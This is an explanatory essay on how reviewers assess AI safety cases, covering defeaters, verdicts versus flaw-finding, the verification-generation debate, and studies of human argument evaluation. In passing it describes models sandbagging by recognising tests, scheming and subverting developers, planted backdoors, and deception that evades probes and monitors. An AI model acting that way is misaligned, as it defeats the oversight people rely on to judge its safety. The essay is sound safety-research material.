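# Reviewing AI safety cases: criticising a given argument and constructing one independently

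## What is an AI safety case, and what do its reviewers do?

A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to justify treating a system as safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment. Since 2024, AI developers and governments have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

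*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage process: the developer produces the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and decision-makers such as a board of directors or a regulator choose whether to go ahead. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The decision depends heavily on the reviewer, whose work can require several different abilities. Someone who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one may still be unable to identify the step at which the bad one fails, let alone write a better one. How strongly these abilities are correlated, in people and in AI models, directly affects how reviews should be run.

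### Origins

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The idea was for regulators to set goals and let developers and operators work out how to meet them, since they know their systems best and detailed rules go out of date in a fast-moving industry. Offshore oil and the railways followed after the disasters of the late 1980s (the Piper Alpha explosion, the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment), and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Safety cases also changed the inspector's job from checking a plant against a rulebook, for example to see whether it has the right valve, to judging whether the reasoning in a safety case is sound.

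Safety cases are widely used, but it is less clear whether they make systems safer. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review drew attention to safety cases that had become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries adopt it because it appears sound, without conclusive evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues also find little empirical evidence, but add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective.

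### The parts of a case

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to the public and worries that it might be able to carry out a certain harmful task, such as breaking into a particular kind of industrial control system. The developer gives the model 50 test tasks of that sort, and it fails all of them. The developer concludes that the model cannot do the harmful task and that the release is safe in this respect. This is an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks the capability that the harm would require.

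Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, define three of the parts:

- A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Here it is "the model cannot do the harmful task", which sits under a broader claim that the release poses no unacceptable risk.
- Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, in this example the log of 50 failed runs.
- An argument is the rule that takes a reader from the evidence to the claim. The developer in the example never wrote it down, but it must be something like "a model that fails 50 tasks of this kind under these conditions will also fail when users try".

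Published safety case work sometimes leaves out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to an AI safety case framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reviewer then has to guess the missing argument before testing it.

The remaining part, context, covers who will use the system, with what access and under what conditions. Buhl and colleagues call this the scope. In their sketch of a case, the developer offers the model to anyone with a free online account. The developer also allows a margin for one year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding (software built around a model to let it act), and has to prepare a new case once improvements use up that margin.

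Context also includes the system boundary, which Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes as a line that the designer draws between the system and its environment. If the designer draws it too tightly, the argument leaves out some risks, but drawing it too widely makes the designer answer for things outside its control. The invented case has a boundary problem because the developer tested the bare model, while users will connect it to web search, a code interpreter and whatever hacking software they can download.

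A safety case has to argue for an outcome, so listing the good practices the developer followed is not enough. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, and presume the system unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A reviewer who rejects the 50-test case has therefore found only that the developer did not show the model to be safe, and still doesn't know whether it is dangerous.

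Safety engineers commonly draw these parts as a diagram, in one of two notations. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) uses a different shape for each of its three elements. The top claim sits above an argument node, which connects it to sub-claims or evidence below. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, calls claims "goals" and draws them as rectangles. It uses parallelograms for the strategies that break goals into smaller ones, circles for the evidence ("solutions"), and rounded boxes for context, placed beside the goal it qualifies. In GSN an author can draw an arrow straight from a goal to a solution without explaining why the evidence supports the goal. Either notation would make the 50-test case look tidy. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, complained that charts yards long had become an end in themselves and that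 top goals assumed the conclusion.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a case. Safety engineers borrow the word from philosophy and distinguish three kinds by what each casts doubt on.

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For example, if an outside tester gets the model to complete the harmful task once, the claim that the model cannot do it is false, however careful the developer's tests were.

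An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the grading script may have marked correct answers as failures, a dozen of the 50 runs may have crashed before the model did anything, or the model may have recognised the test and failed on purpose. In each case, the log no longer shows what the developer thought it showed.

An *undercutting* defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. Even if all 50 failures are genuine and the claim is true, the failures do not support it. The invented case has two such defeaters, which work differently.

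One of them is statistical. Suppose the model succeeds on a task of this sort with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance of 50 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$, and the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

So the tests are compatible with a success rate of nearly 6%, or about one attempt in 17. At that rate, a user who tried 20 times would have roughly a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, so "cannot" is much too strong a word. For comparison, the illustrative safety objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues treats even a one in ten million risk per year of an event that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable. A success rate per attempt and a catastrophe rate per year are different quantities, and it would take a lot of further argument to get from the first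 to the second.

More testing helps with this defeater. With 299 straight failures the bound falls to 1%, and with about 3,000 it falls to 0.1%.

More testing of the same kind would not fix the other problem, the missing tools. The 6% is a bound on the model's success rate without tools. Even if the developer ran a million such tests and brought the bound close to zero, it would still have no estimate for a user who has the tools. The calculation also assumes that the 50 tasks are a fair sample of what users will attempt, which a reviewer would want to check separately.

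### Four things a reviewer may have to produce

The person who commissions a review can ask for quite different products, and each of them looks different on the 50-test case.

A **verdict** is an overall judgement of whether the argument supports its conclusion. Here the correct verdict is that it does not. A verdict is easy to score if somebody knows the right answer, but it is a weak measure of understanding. A reviewer who distrusts all inability arguments would give the correct verdict on this one without having noticed the tools.

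**Flaw finding** means naming the particular step, assumption, piece of evidence or omission that makes the argument fail. For example, a reviewer might write, "The tests withheld tools that users will have, so the model's failure in the tests does not show that it would fail in use." A comment such as "The evidence seems thin" is not enough, because it doesn't identify what is wrong with the evidence. It also matters which flaw the reviewer finds. In the same example, a reviewer who objects only to the sample size is right, but the developer can answer by running 3,000 more tests without tools, and will then release the model with the larger mistake still in place. A counter-case goes further by setting out, with evidence, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

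An **alternative** is a repaired or different argument that the reviewer offers after reading the developer's. Here, the reviewer could shrink the claim to what the tests support ("without tools, the model succeeds on fewer than 6% of tasks like these"), though that would probably be useless for the release decision. They could propose collecting new evidence from several hundred runs in which the model has the tools that users will have and a skilled person tries to make it succeed. Or they could drop the claim that the model is incapable and argue that safeguards will stop misuse, which would require the developer to test the safeguards. All of these take knowledge that reaching the verdict did not, such as which tools matter and how much skilled help changes the result. The new argument can also have flaws, so someone has to review it too.

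**Independent construction** means building an analysis of the same system without first seeing the developer's. The reviewer gets the model, the release plan and perhaps the training records, and asks how the release could lead to the harm. They might list the tools that users have, watch how an intruder really works, and discover that the model fails at the whole task but manages each stage when a person splits it up. The developer's 50 tests would not have revealed this, because they treated the task as a single unit. Independent construction differs from an alternative only in that the reviewer has not read the developer's analysis beforehand, but it usually takes much more time and access, because the reviewer has to redo the developer's work.

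Proposals for review often don't specify which of these tasks reviewers should do. For example, Lee and colleagues imagine a "validator" with which government bodies or accredited third parties examine a case's integrity, completeness and consistency, check that the evidence is authentic and assess whether controls still work. Most of this work is finding flaws to support a verdict, though checking completeness is harder to classify. Reviewers can compare a case with a checklist of standard risks, but to notice a risk that isn't on any list, they have to construct part of the argument themselves.

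### Safety cases at AI developers in 2026

According to Feakins and colleagues, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both include safety cases in their frameworks for handling severe risks. Google DeepMind has published a safety case about scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, and outsiders have since examined the case. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose, and the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed some of them.

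Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety-engineering tradition at York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the case during design and keep working on it until the system goes out of service. Frontier AI developers tend to write theirs once the model exists, and to argue that it is safe because testers could not find a problem. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are one step among many. The 50-test case is an extreme example of what they object to, since it has no evidence from before the model was finished.

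OpenAI has moved the practice earlier, into training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes producing structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

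The accompanying review procedure requires more than one of the four products. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must look for flaws in the safety argument, make their own assessment of the risk, and present both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case and deliver verdicts, and each of them can veto the run. The dissenter's risk assessment is closer to an alternative than to independent construction, because the dissenter has already seen the training team's argument.

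In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the guidelines were far better than existing practice, but doubted that following all of them would produce a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries was that they rely on listing risks.

By 18 November the company was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment.

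Outsiders have a part as well. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), whose work, in the company's words as quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is "complementing our safety cases". Apollo will put a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
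- strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring such subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will have access to models, training data and monitoring systems and can run its own tests, which is far more than a reader of a finished document gets. But the arrangement starts from a list of claims, so Apollo's task falls between looking for flaws in an argument and building one from scratch.

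## Why might judging an argument be easier than finding its flaw or building another?

A safety case fails if it contains one serious flaw and succeeds only if it contains none. Write $F(x)$ for "$x$ is a flaw serious enough to defeat the case". A reviewer who rejects the case is claiming that at least one such flaw exists, and a reviewer who accepts it is claiming that none does:

$$\text{reject: } \exists x\, F(x) \qquad\qquad \text{accept: } \forall x\, \neg F(x)$$

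A reviewer can justify rejecting a safety case with one example of how it fails, but to justify accepting it, the reviewer has to rule out every way it could fail, including ways nobody has thought of.

Even the known possibilities can be too many to test. Suppose a release has 20 features that users can switch on or off, such as web search, a code interpreter or long-term memory, which makes $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. An outside tester can refute the claim that the model is harmless in all of them by finding one in which it does harm. To prove the claim by testing alone, the developer would have to test every combination. In practice the developer tests a few and argues that the rest are similar, and the reviewer has to judge that argument.

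A reviewer can correctly reject an argument without finding its flaw. A well-known piece of school algebra appears to prove that 1 = 2. Anyone can reject it because its conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but noticing that one line divides by zero takes some algebra. Similarly, if an outside tester has already made a model do something harmful that its safety case rules out, the reviewer can correctly reject the case, but the developer still won't know which part of the argument is wrong.

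Finding the flaw doesn't supply a better argument either. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the gap. Heawood could repair the argument only enough to prove a weaker claim, that five colours are enough. The four-colour claim wasn't proved until 1976, and the proof needed a computer. This example comes from mathematics, where people agree unusually well on what counts as a mistake.

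### What a good score on verdicts can hide

Imagine that a reviewer examines 100 safety cases, of which 30 are flawed and 70 are sound.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 flawed cases | 24 | 6 |
| 70 sound cases | 14 | 56 |

The reviewer gives the right verdict on 24 + 56 = 80 of the 100 cases. Someone who accepted every case unread would be right on 70, so the reviewer does better, but by only 10 cases.

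Now suppose that the reviewer names the real flaw in 12 of the 24 flawed cases they reject, and objects to something harmless in the other 12. They then find the flaw in 12 of 30 flawed cases, or 40%, which is half the rate at which they reject flawed cases. Developers receive 38 rejections but learn what to repair from only 12. The other 26 direct them to something harmless, and 14 of those concern cases that needed no repair. Developers cannot easily tell which kind of rejection they have received.

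How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If rejections are final, 6 of the 30 flawed cases are approved. Suppose instead that each developer fixes exactly what the reviewer named, and the reviewer then approves the case. Of the 24 flawed cases that were rejected, 12 come back repaired and 12 come back with the real flaw untouched. Adding the 6 approved the first time, 18 cases are approved with their flaws intact. That figure is pessimistic, because a careful reviewer would read the second version afresh and catch some of the remaining flaws. But reviewers clearly need to be better at finding flaws when developers can revise and resubmit than when rejections are final.

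### Quick to check, slow to find

People who think judging is easier often draw a comparison with computer science. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a finished grid is trivial. Similarly, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 is right.

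A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one as quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

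When reviewing a safety case, confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out can be easier than finding it. Once a reviewer has said that the tests in the invented 50-test case withheld tools that users will have, a second reader can confirm it from the test protocol in minutes. The first reviewer had to search for the flaw, which takes longer. A reviewer who wants to accept the case has an even harder task, because there is no single finding that a second reader could check to confirm that the case has no serious flaw. Showing this is more like showing that a Sudoku has no solution, which can take a long search.

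The comparison is also biased towards checking being easier, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

Safety cases have no agreed checking procedure. In the discussion under John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), one commenter uses the example of choosing a fridge. To put this problem in NP, the buyer would need a formula that is true exactly when a given fridge is the best one by the buyer's own long-term values, and nobody knows how to write it. Another commenter replies that this doesn't make the choice hard in the mathematical sense, because it is not yet a mathematical problem and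 complexity classes don't apply to it. The second commenter is right, and the same is true of "is this release safe enough?", so a safety reviewer would learn very little from finding out whether P equals NP.

The difference matters most when the developer has left something out. Everything that the rules of Sudoku refer to is in the grid. A safety case might list 12 hazards and argue correctly that each has a probability of at most one in a million. The total risk $R$ then satisfies

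$$R \le \frac{12}{1{,}000{,}000} + r_{\text{omitted}},$$

where $r_{\text{omitted}}$ is the risk from everything that is not on the list. A reviewer who goes through the document line by line will find 12 sound arguments and no mistake. To notice the last term, the reviewer has to think about the system, and ask what else could go wrong with it.

An argument can also be flawed in how it combines its evidence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that an overall safety assessment can be catastrophically wrong even if no individual piece of evidence is, because errors in different pieces can share a cause. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. If they always fail together, for example because the model recognises all three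 as tests and behaves well, the chance is 10%. All three test reports can be accurate in either case, so a reviewer can find this flaw only by working out how the tests might fail together, which means building an analysis that the developer may never have written down.

### The dispute over alignment research

Disagreement about these questions is sharpest in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Some researchers want AI models to do much of this work and people to check the results, which makes sense only if checking the work is substantially easier than doing it.

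Jan Leike argues that judging is easier in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay defending OpenAI's approach at the time. He gives examples from many fields, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers who can compare smartphones they could never build. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the same was true "for a lot of tasks that we care about, including alignment research".

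Leike's best evidence comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This shows some signal, but much of the agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees that chose at random would still agree $0.25^2 + 0.75^2$, or 62.5%, of the time. The 77% covers about two-fifths of the distance from there to perfect agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts were right, since two committees could reject the same paper for different reasons, both of them mistaken.

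Leike says that his examples do not prove the point for alignment research, and he lists exceptions. One is that it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given scribble is yours. An author who wants to deceive can also make checking much harder. For example, someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and an evaluator who has never heard of this technique will miss it.

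Leike's other caveat concerns code that a reviewer can't run to see what happens, because it might be dangerous. Although he is a well-known optimist about evaluation, he concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. Safety reviewers will sometimes be in the same position, because nobody can deliberately cause the harm that a safety case is about to test the argument.

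Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has made the claim in stronger terms: in research and development, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field. He mentions physics, where checking that general relativity explains the observations is easier than inventing it, and chips, where a buyer can run the finished product. Neither example transfers well to safety cases, for the reason just given. (His public statements are some years old, and a commenter under Wentworth's post warns that they may lag behind his present beliefs.)

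Two of Christiano's other points apply better to safety cases. The first is that whoever commissions the work can refuse borderline results. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high and can't tell whether the one you get is tall enough, you can ask for a taller one. A safety reviewer can likewise ask for a wider margin, because the burden of proof is on the developer. But this works only for quantities that somebody has thought to measure, so in the 50-test case, asking for more tests would not expose the missing tools.

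Christiano also distinguishes finding a security hole from confirming one. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a hole, because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the defender has to check everywhere, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. For safety cases, this suggests having many people or AI models search for flaws and leaving the reviewer to confirm them. However, the reviewer still has to decide at some point that no serious flaw remains, and fixing the reported ones doesn't establish that.

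Wentworth disagrees with Christiano about how well people can judge what they delegate. He expects that if he researched any object in his house in depth, such as the keyboard, chair or fridge, he would usually find problems that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen gives him a sore neck hours later, and he doesn't connect the two. Buyers don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers overlook. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI.

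Several commenters object that Wentworth has changed the question. "Verification is easier than generation" is a comparison, so a chair with hidden defects refutes it only if building a better chair is easier than noticing the defects. The objection works against the household examples. Wentworth answers that for AI risk he needs much less, because a single property that is both necessary for survival and hard to verify is enough to block delegation. That answer fits safety cases closely, since accepting one means accepting that every necessary property holds. It shows that acceptance is hard, but not that building a better case is any easier, because a reviewer who doesn't know that tools matter would also leave them out of their own case. On his account, finding an omission and building a good argument depend on the same knowledge of which questions to ask, but a reviewer can often reach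 a verdict without it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith considers the dispute separately for three kinds of research, sorted by how people can evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they can check claims with experiments and mathematics. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their disagreements last a very long time.

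A single safety case can raise all three kinds of question. In the 50-test case, whether the model failed 50 times is a matter of counting. Whether it would also fail with tools is a scientific question, and the reviewer can ask for an experiment to answer it. Whether the developer has thought of all the important hazards, and how the evidence as a whole adds up, are largely conceptual questions. Carlsmith says that any adequate safety case is at least partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. Leike's optimism is therefore most plausible for the counting and the experiments, and Wentworth's pessimism for the hazards and the overall judgement, so a reviewer who does well on the first two may still give the wrong verdict.

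Carlsmith also points out that evaluators rarely judge a piece of work by its content alone. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because few suspects could invent one so good. Reviewers likewise use what they know about the author. A developer's long record of careful testing, with no sign of concealment, is a legitimate reason to trust its results and can make verdicts more accurate, but it doesn't help reviewers locate a flaw. Such evidence is also weaker when an AI model writes part of the case, because reviewers know less about how the model came to write what it did.

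Bowkis and colleagues give a further reason for caution about AI-written cases. Developers train models to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that human judges miss. A reviewer who catches most mistakes in cases written by people could do much worse on cases written by models, even if the models make fewer mistakes overall. Bowkis and colleagues infer this from how training works and do not measure the size of the effect. They and Carlsmith agree that it would be serious because a flawed safety case may lead to a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error, whereas in most research someone eventually discovers it and tries again.

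### When building is easier than criticising

Judging an argument can also be harder than building one. Someone who multiplies the primes 83 and 97 knows that the result has exactly two prime factors. Someone who receives only the result has to factor it to find out, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for a number several hundred digits long. The builder has an advantage because they can choose steps they control, while a reviewer has to follow whatever steps the author chose.

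Authors can give back some of this advantage by showing their work, in this example by supplying 83 and 97. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave handwritten signatures as an exception to his rule, and an audience member pointed to digital signatures, which are very hard to forge and which everyone can verify, because mathematicians designed them that way. A developer can similarly choose a safety argument because outsiders can check it, even if a cleverer one is available.

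Suppose a company wants to use a model internally to sort documents, and asks a security engineer to review the safety case. The developer's argument depends on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and is meant to raise an alarm when the model is being deceptive. The developer tested the probe on models that researchers had instructed to lie, and it caught nearly all of them. The engineer has never worked with probes and sees nothing wrong. But a model that deceives people for reasons of its own may not show the same internal activity as one following an instruction to lie, so the test results do not support the claim that the probe would catch such a model.

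The same engineer could easily write a sound argument for this deployment, even though she missed the flaw in the original. She would run the model on a machine with no network connection, give it no passwords, and let it only sort documents into ten folders, which a person would check before anyone relied on them. She has built systems like this for years and can test each restriction herself.

Sometimes a flaw is hard to notice but trivial to fix. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it, even though renaming the file takes only a few seconds.

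The engineer's success could even make the missed flaw more dangerous. Her restrictions make the document sorter safe whether or not the probe works, so months without an incident would not be evidence that it does. If the developer then relied on the same probe for a model with network access, the favourable review and the clean record would both look like evidence that the probe works.

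## How well do people find flaws and produce alternatives?

The security engineer who misses a flaw in someone else's argument and then writes a sound one of her own is invented, and we can only learn how common such people are from experiments. The closest experiments used logic puzzles, school-level proofs, social questions and medical papers instead of AI safety cases. Most participants were students or members of the public.

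### Verdicts on other people's arguments

People seem to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), explain this by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing, because speakers need reasons that will persuade others and listeners need to tell good reasons from bad ones. If they are right, we would expect people to settle for weak arguments when they speak and be more demanding when they listen.

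In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people heard arguments for a compulsory exam at the end of university. Some heard strong arguments, such as that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed one. Others heard weak arguments, such as a graduate student saying that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. Among people the exam would affect, the strong arguments were much more persuasive than the weak ones.

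In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) compared the two roles directly. They gave five short logic problems to each of 237 people recruited online in the United States. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reasons. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers attributed to the participant an answer they hadn't given, and presented their real answer and argument as somebody else's.

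About half the participants (53%) later said that they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The rest rejected their own arguments 56% of the time. A second experiment, with 174 people, gave similar results:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 64 arguments for a wrong answer | 42 (66%) | 22 |
| Experiment 1: 44 arguments for the right answer | 18 (41%) | 26 |
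| Experiment 2: 49 arguments for a wrong answer | 34 (69%) | 15 |
| Experiment 2: 37 arguments for the right answer | 16 (43%) | 21 |

In the second experiment, participants also gave a quick answer before writing out their reasons. Writing the reasons did little to correct mistakes. Participants changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They became more discriminating only when they thought the argument was someone else's.

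That is good evidence for having someone other than the author check an argument, but the participants' verdicts weren't very accurate. In the first experiment, they accepted an argument for the right answer or rejected one for a wrong answer in 42 + 26 = 68 of 108 cases, or 63%. Someone who rejected every argument unread would have been right in 64 cases, or 59%. In the second experiment, the figures were 64% and 57%.

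Participants also didn't have to find the mistake in an argument to reject it. They always saw two answers, one supposedly their own and one that the argument supported, and one of the two was right. They could have simply chosen the answer that looked better.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover article about the study, points out another weakness. The people who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems, so the remaining participants may have paid little attention to the problems or to their own answers. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed the switch, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. The researchers excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed, which was deliberately cautious, since only a third of those people could say which problem had been altered. As a result, however, the findings describe the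 less successful half of the sample.

Whether a reviewer agrees with the conclusion may matter more than who wrote the argument. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people accepted most arguments for conclusions they already believed, and rejected invalid arguments not much more often than valid ones. They were much better at telling the two apart when they disagreed with the conclusion. An author nearly always agrees with the conclusion, but a colleague on another team who wants the model released on time might agree with it too.

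Trust in the author seems to have less effect. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an attempt to test this by giving people equally strong arguments from sources they either strongly trusted or strongly distrusted. The source did not seem to change how people evaluated the arguments. However, Mercier and Sperber expect the source to affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, which could matter more for a long safety case than for a short argument in an experiment.

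### Solving a problem and checking a solution

The best evidence that people can recognise a good argument they could not have produced comes from group discussions. In the Wason selection task, a standard puzzle in the psychology of reasoning, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other".

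The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. A vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone. Mercier and Sperber report that the figure rose to 80% when people worked in groups.

If each person has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, only about 41% of groups of five ($1 - 0.9^5$) would include someone who could solve it alone. So many of the successful groups probably worked out the answer together, by correcting one another's mistakes. In the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only after someone had convinced them, so they were not just following whoever seemed cleverest.

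However, this works for problems whose answers people can demonstrate to each other, and it also needs disagreement. Mercier and Sperber note that when committee members already agree but have to discuss the matter anyway, they hear more arguments for their shared view, don't examine those arguments critically, and become more confident. A panel of safety reviewers who all expect a model to be safe would be in this position.

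Mathematical proofs also have agreed standards, but students are poor at checking whether a proof meets them. Selden and Selden, in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), showed four student-written arguments to eight undergraduates who were studying mathematics or training to teach it. Each argument was supposed to prove that if 3 divides $n^2$, then 3 divides $n$. The students tended to focus on surface features, and their initial verdicts were about as accurate as guesses.

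To see how a bad proof of this theorem can look convincing, suppose somebody writes: "Let $n = 3k$. Then $n^2 = 9k^2 = 3(3k^2)$, so 3 divides $n^2$." Every line is correct, but the argument proves the converse, that if 3 divides $n$ then 3 divides $n^2$. A real proof can start from a number that 3 does not divide, which must have the form $3k+1$ or $3k+2$, and show that 3 does not divide its square either:

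$$(3k+1)^2 = 3(3k^2+2k)+1, \qquad (3k+2)^2 = 3(3k^2+4k+1)+1.$$

A reader who checks the bad proof line by line will find no mistake, and has to compare the last line with the theorem to see the flaw. Some undergraduates in later studies accepted proofs of the converse, and a few admitted that they had not read the theorem first. Safety cases can fail in the same way, for example by showing that a model without tools cannot do something when the claim is about a model with tools.

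A post on Phys-L, a mailing list for physics teachers, titled *A question about s paper in Jour of Research in Math Ed*, reports that only two of the eight students who judged the proofs could have written one themselves. If so, the other six were judging proofs of something they could not prove. The group as a whole judged badly. The sample is tiny and the report is second-hand, but it doesn't suggest that these students were much better at judging proofs than at writing them.

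The problem goes beyond those eight students. Weber (2008), citing several studies, concludes that mathematics majors and mathematics teachers cannot tell whether an argument is a valid proof. Professional mathematicians do better, and reliably reject an argument that proves the converse of the stated claim. But *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) found that even mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid.

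The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features, while the mathematicians more often looked back and forth between one line and the next. Inglis and Alcock interpret the looking back and forth as an effort to work out the unstated reason a line follows from the one before. A safety reviewer has to do the same when a case puts a claim directly above its evidence without the argument that connects them.

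### Counterarguments and rival explanations

A reviewer who has to say what is wrong with an argument must come up with objections as well as judge it. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn studied this skill for *The Skills of Argument* (1991). She interviewed 160 people at length, from teenagers to people in their sixties, about why prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school, and what causes unemployment. She asked for their theories, their evidence, what someone who disagreed might say, and how they would reply.

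Kuhn distinguished counterarguments, which have to bear on the original theory, from alternative theories. If someone believes that family problems make children fail at school, "No, bad schools do" is an alternative theory that leaves the original one unexamined. According to the book's chapter *Counterarguments* (1991), the most cogent counterarguments show that the supposed cause is not enough to produce the effect or is not needed for it. For example, many children from troubled families might do as well at school as everyone else.

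Kuhn (1993), in *Science as Argument*, gives the average success rates across the three topics:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Name an alternative theory | about 60% |
| Give a counterargument to their own theory | about 50% |
| Give genuine evidence for their own theory | about 40% |
| Rebut the other side by weighing both theories | 25% |

When asked for a counterargument, many people gave an alternative theory instead. Others didn't see why they should try. "If I knew the evidence that I'm wrong, I wouldn't say what I'm saying," one of them told the interviewer.

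Kuhn set a low bar for alternatives, so these figures don't establish that producing one is easier than finding a flaw. An alternative could be a single sentence naming another possible cause of school failure, and it didn't have to be right, whereas someone who offers an alternative safety argument has to show that it works. More usefully for reviewers, people who could produce genuine evidence were also more likely to produce alternative theories.

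The interviews also tested whether people could recognise bad evidence. Kuhn described a study of 25 prisoners or pupils, with no control group, in which three experts each found evidence for a different cause. The study could not support any one cause over the others, but most people thought it agreed with their own theory. Five philosophy graduate students, included as experts in reasoning, all pointed out that the evidence was useless.

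In a review of Deanna Kuhn's *The Skills of Argument*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (1992) wondered what the philosophers would have said about useful evidence. Someone who dismisses all evidence will always spot bad evidence, so a test of skill has to include some good evidence too.

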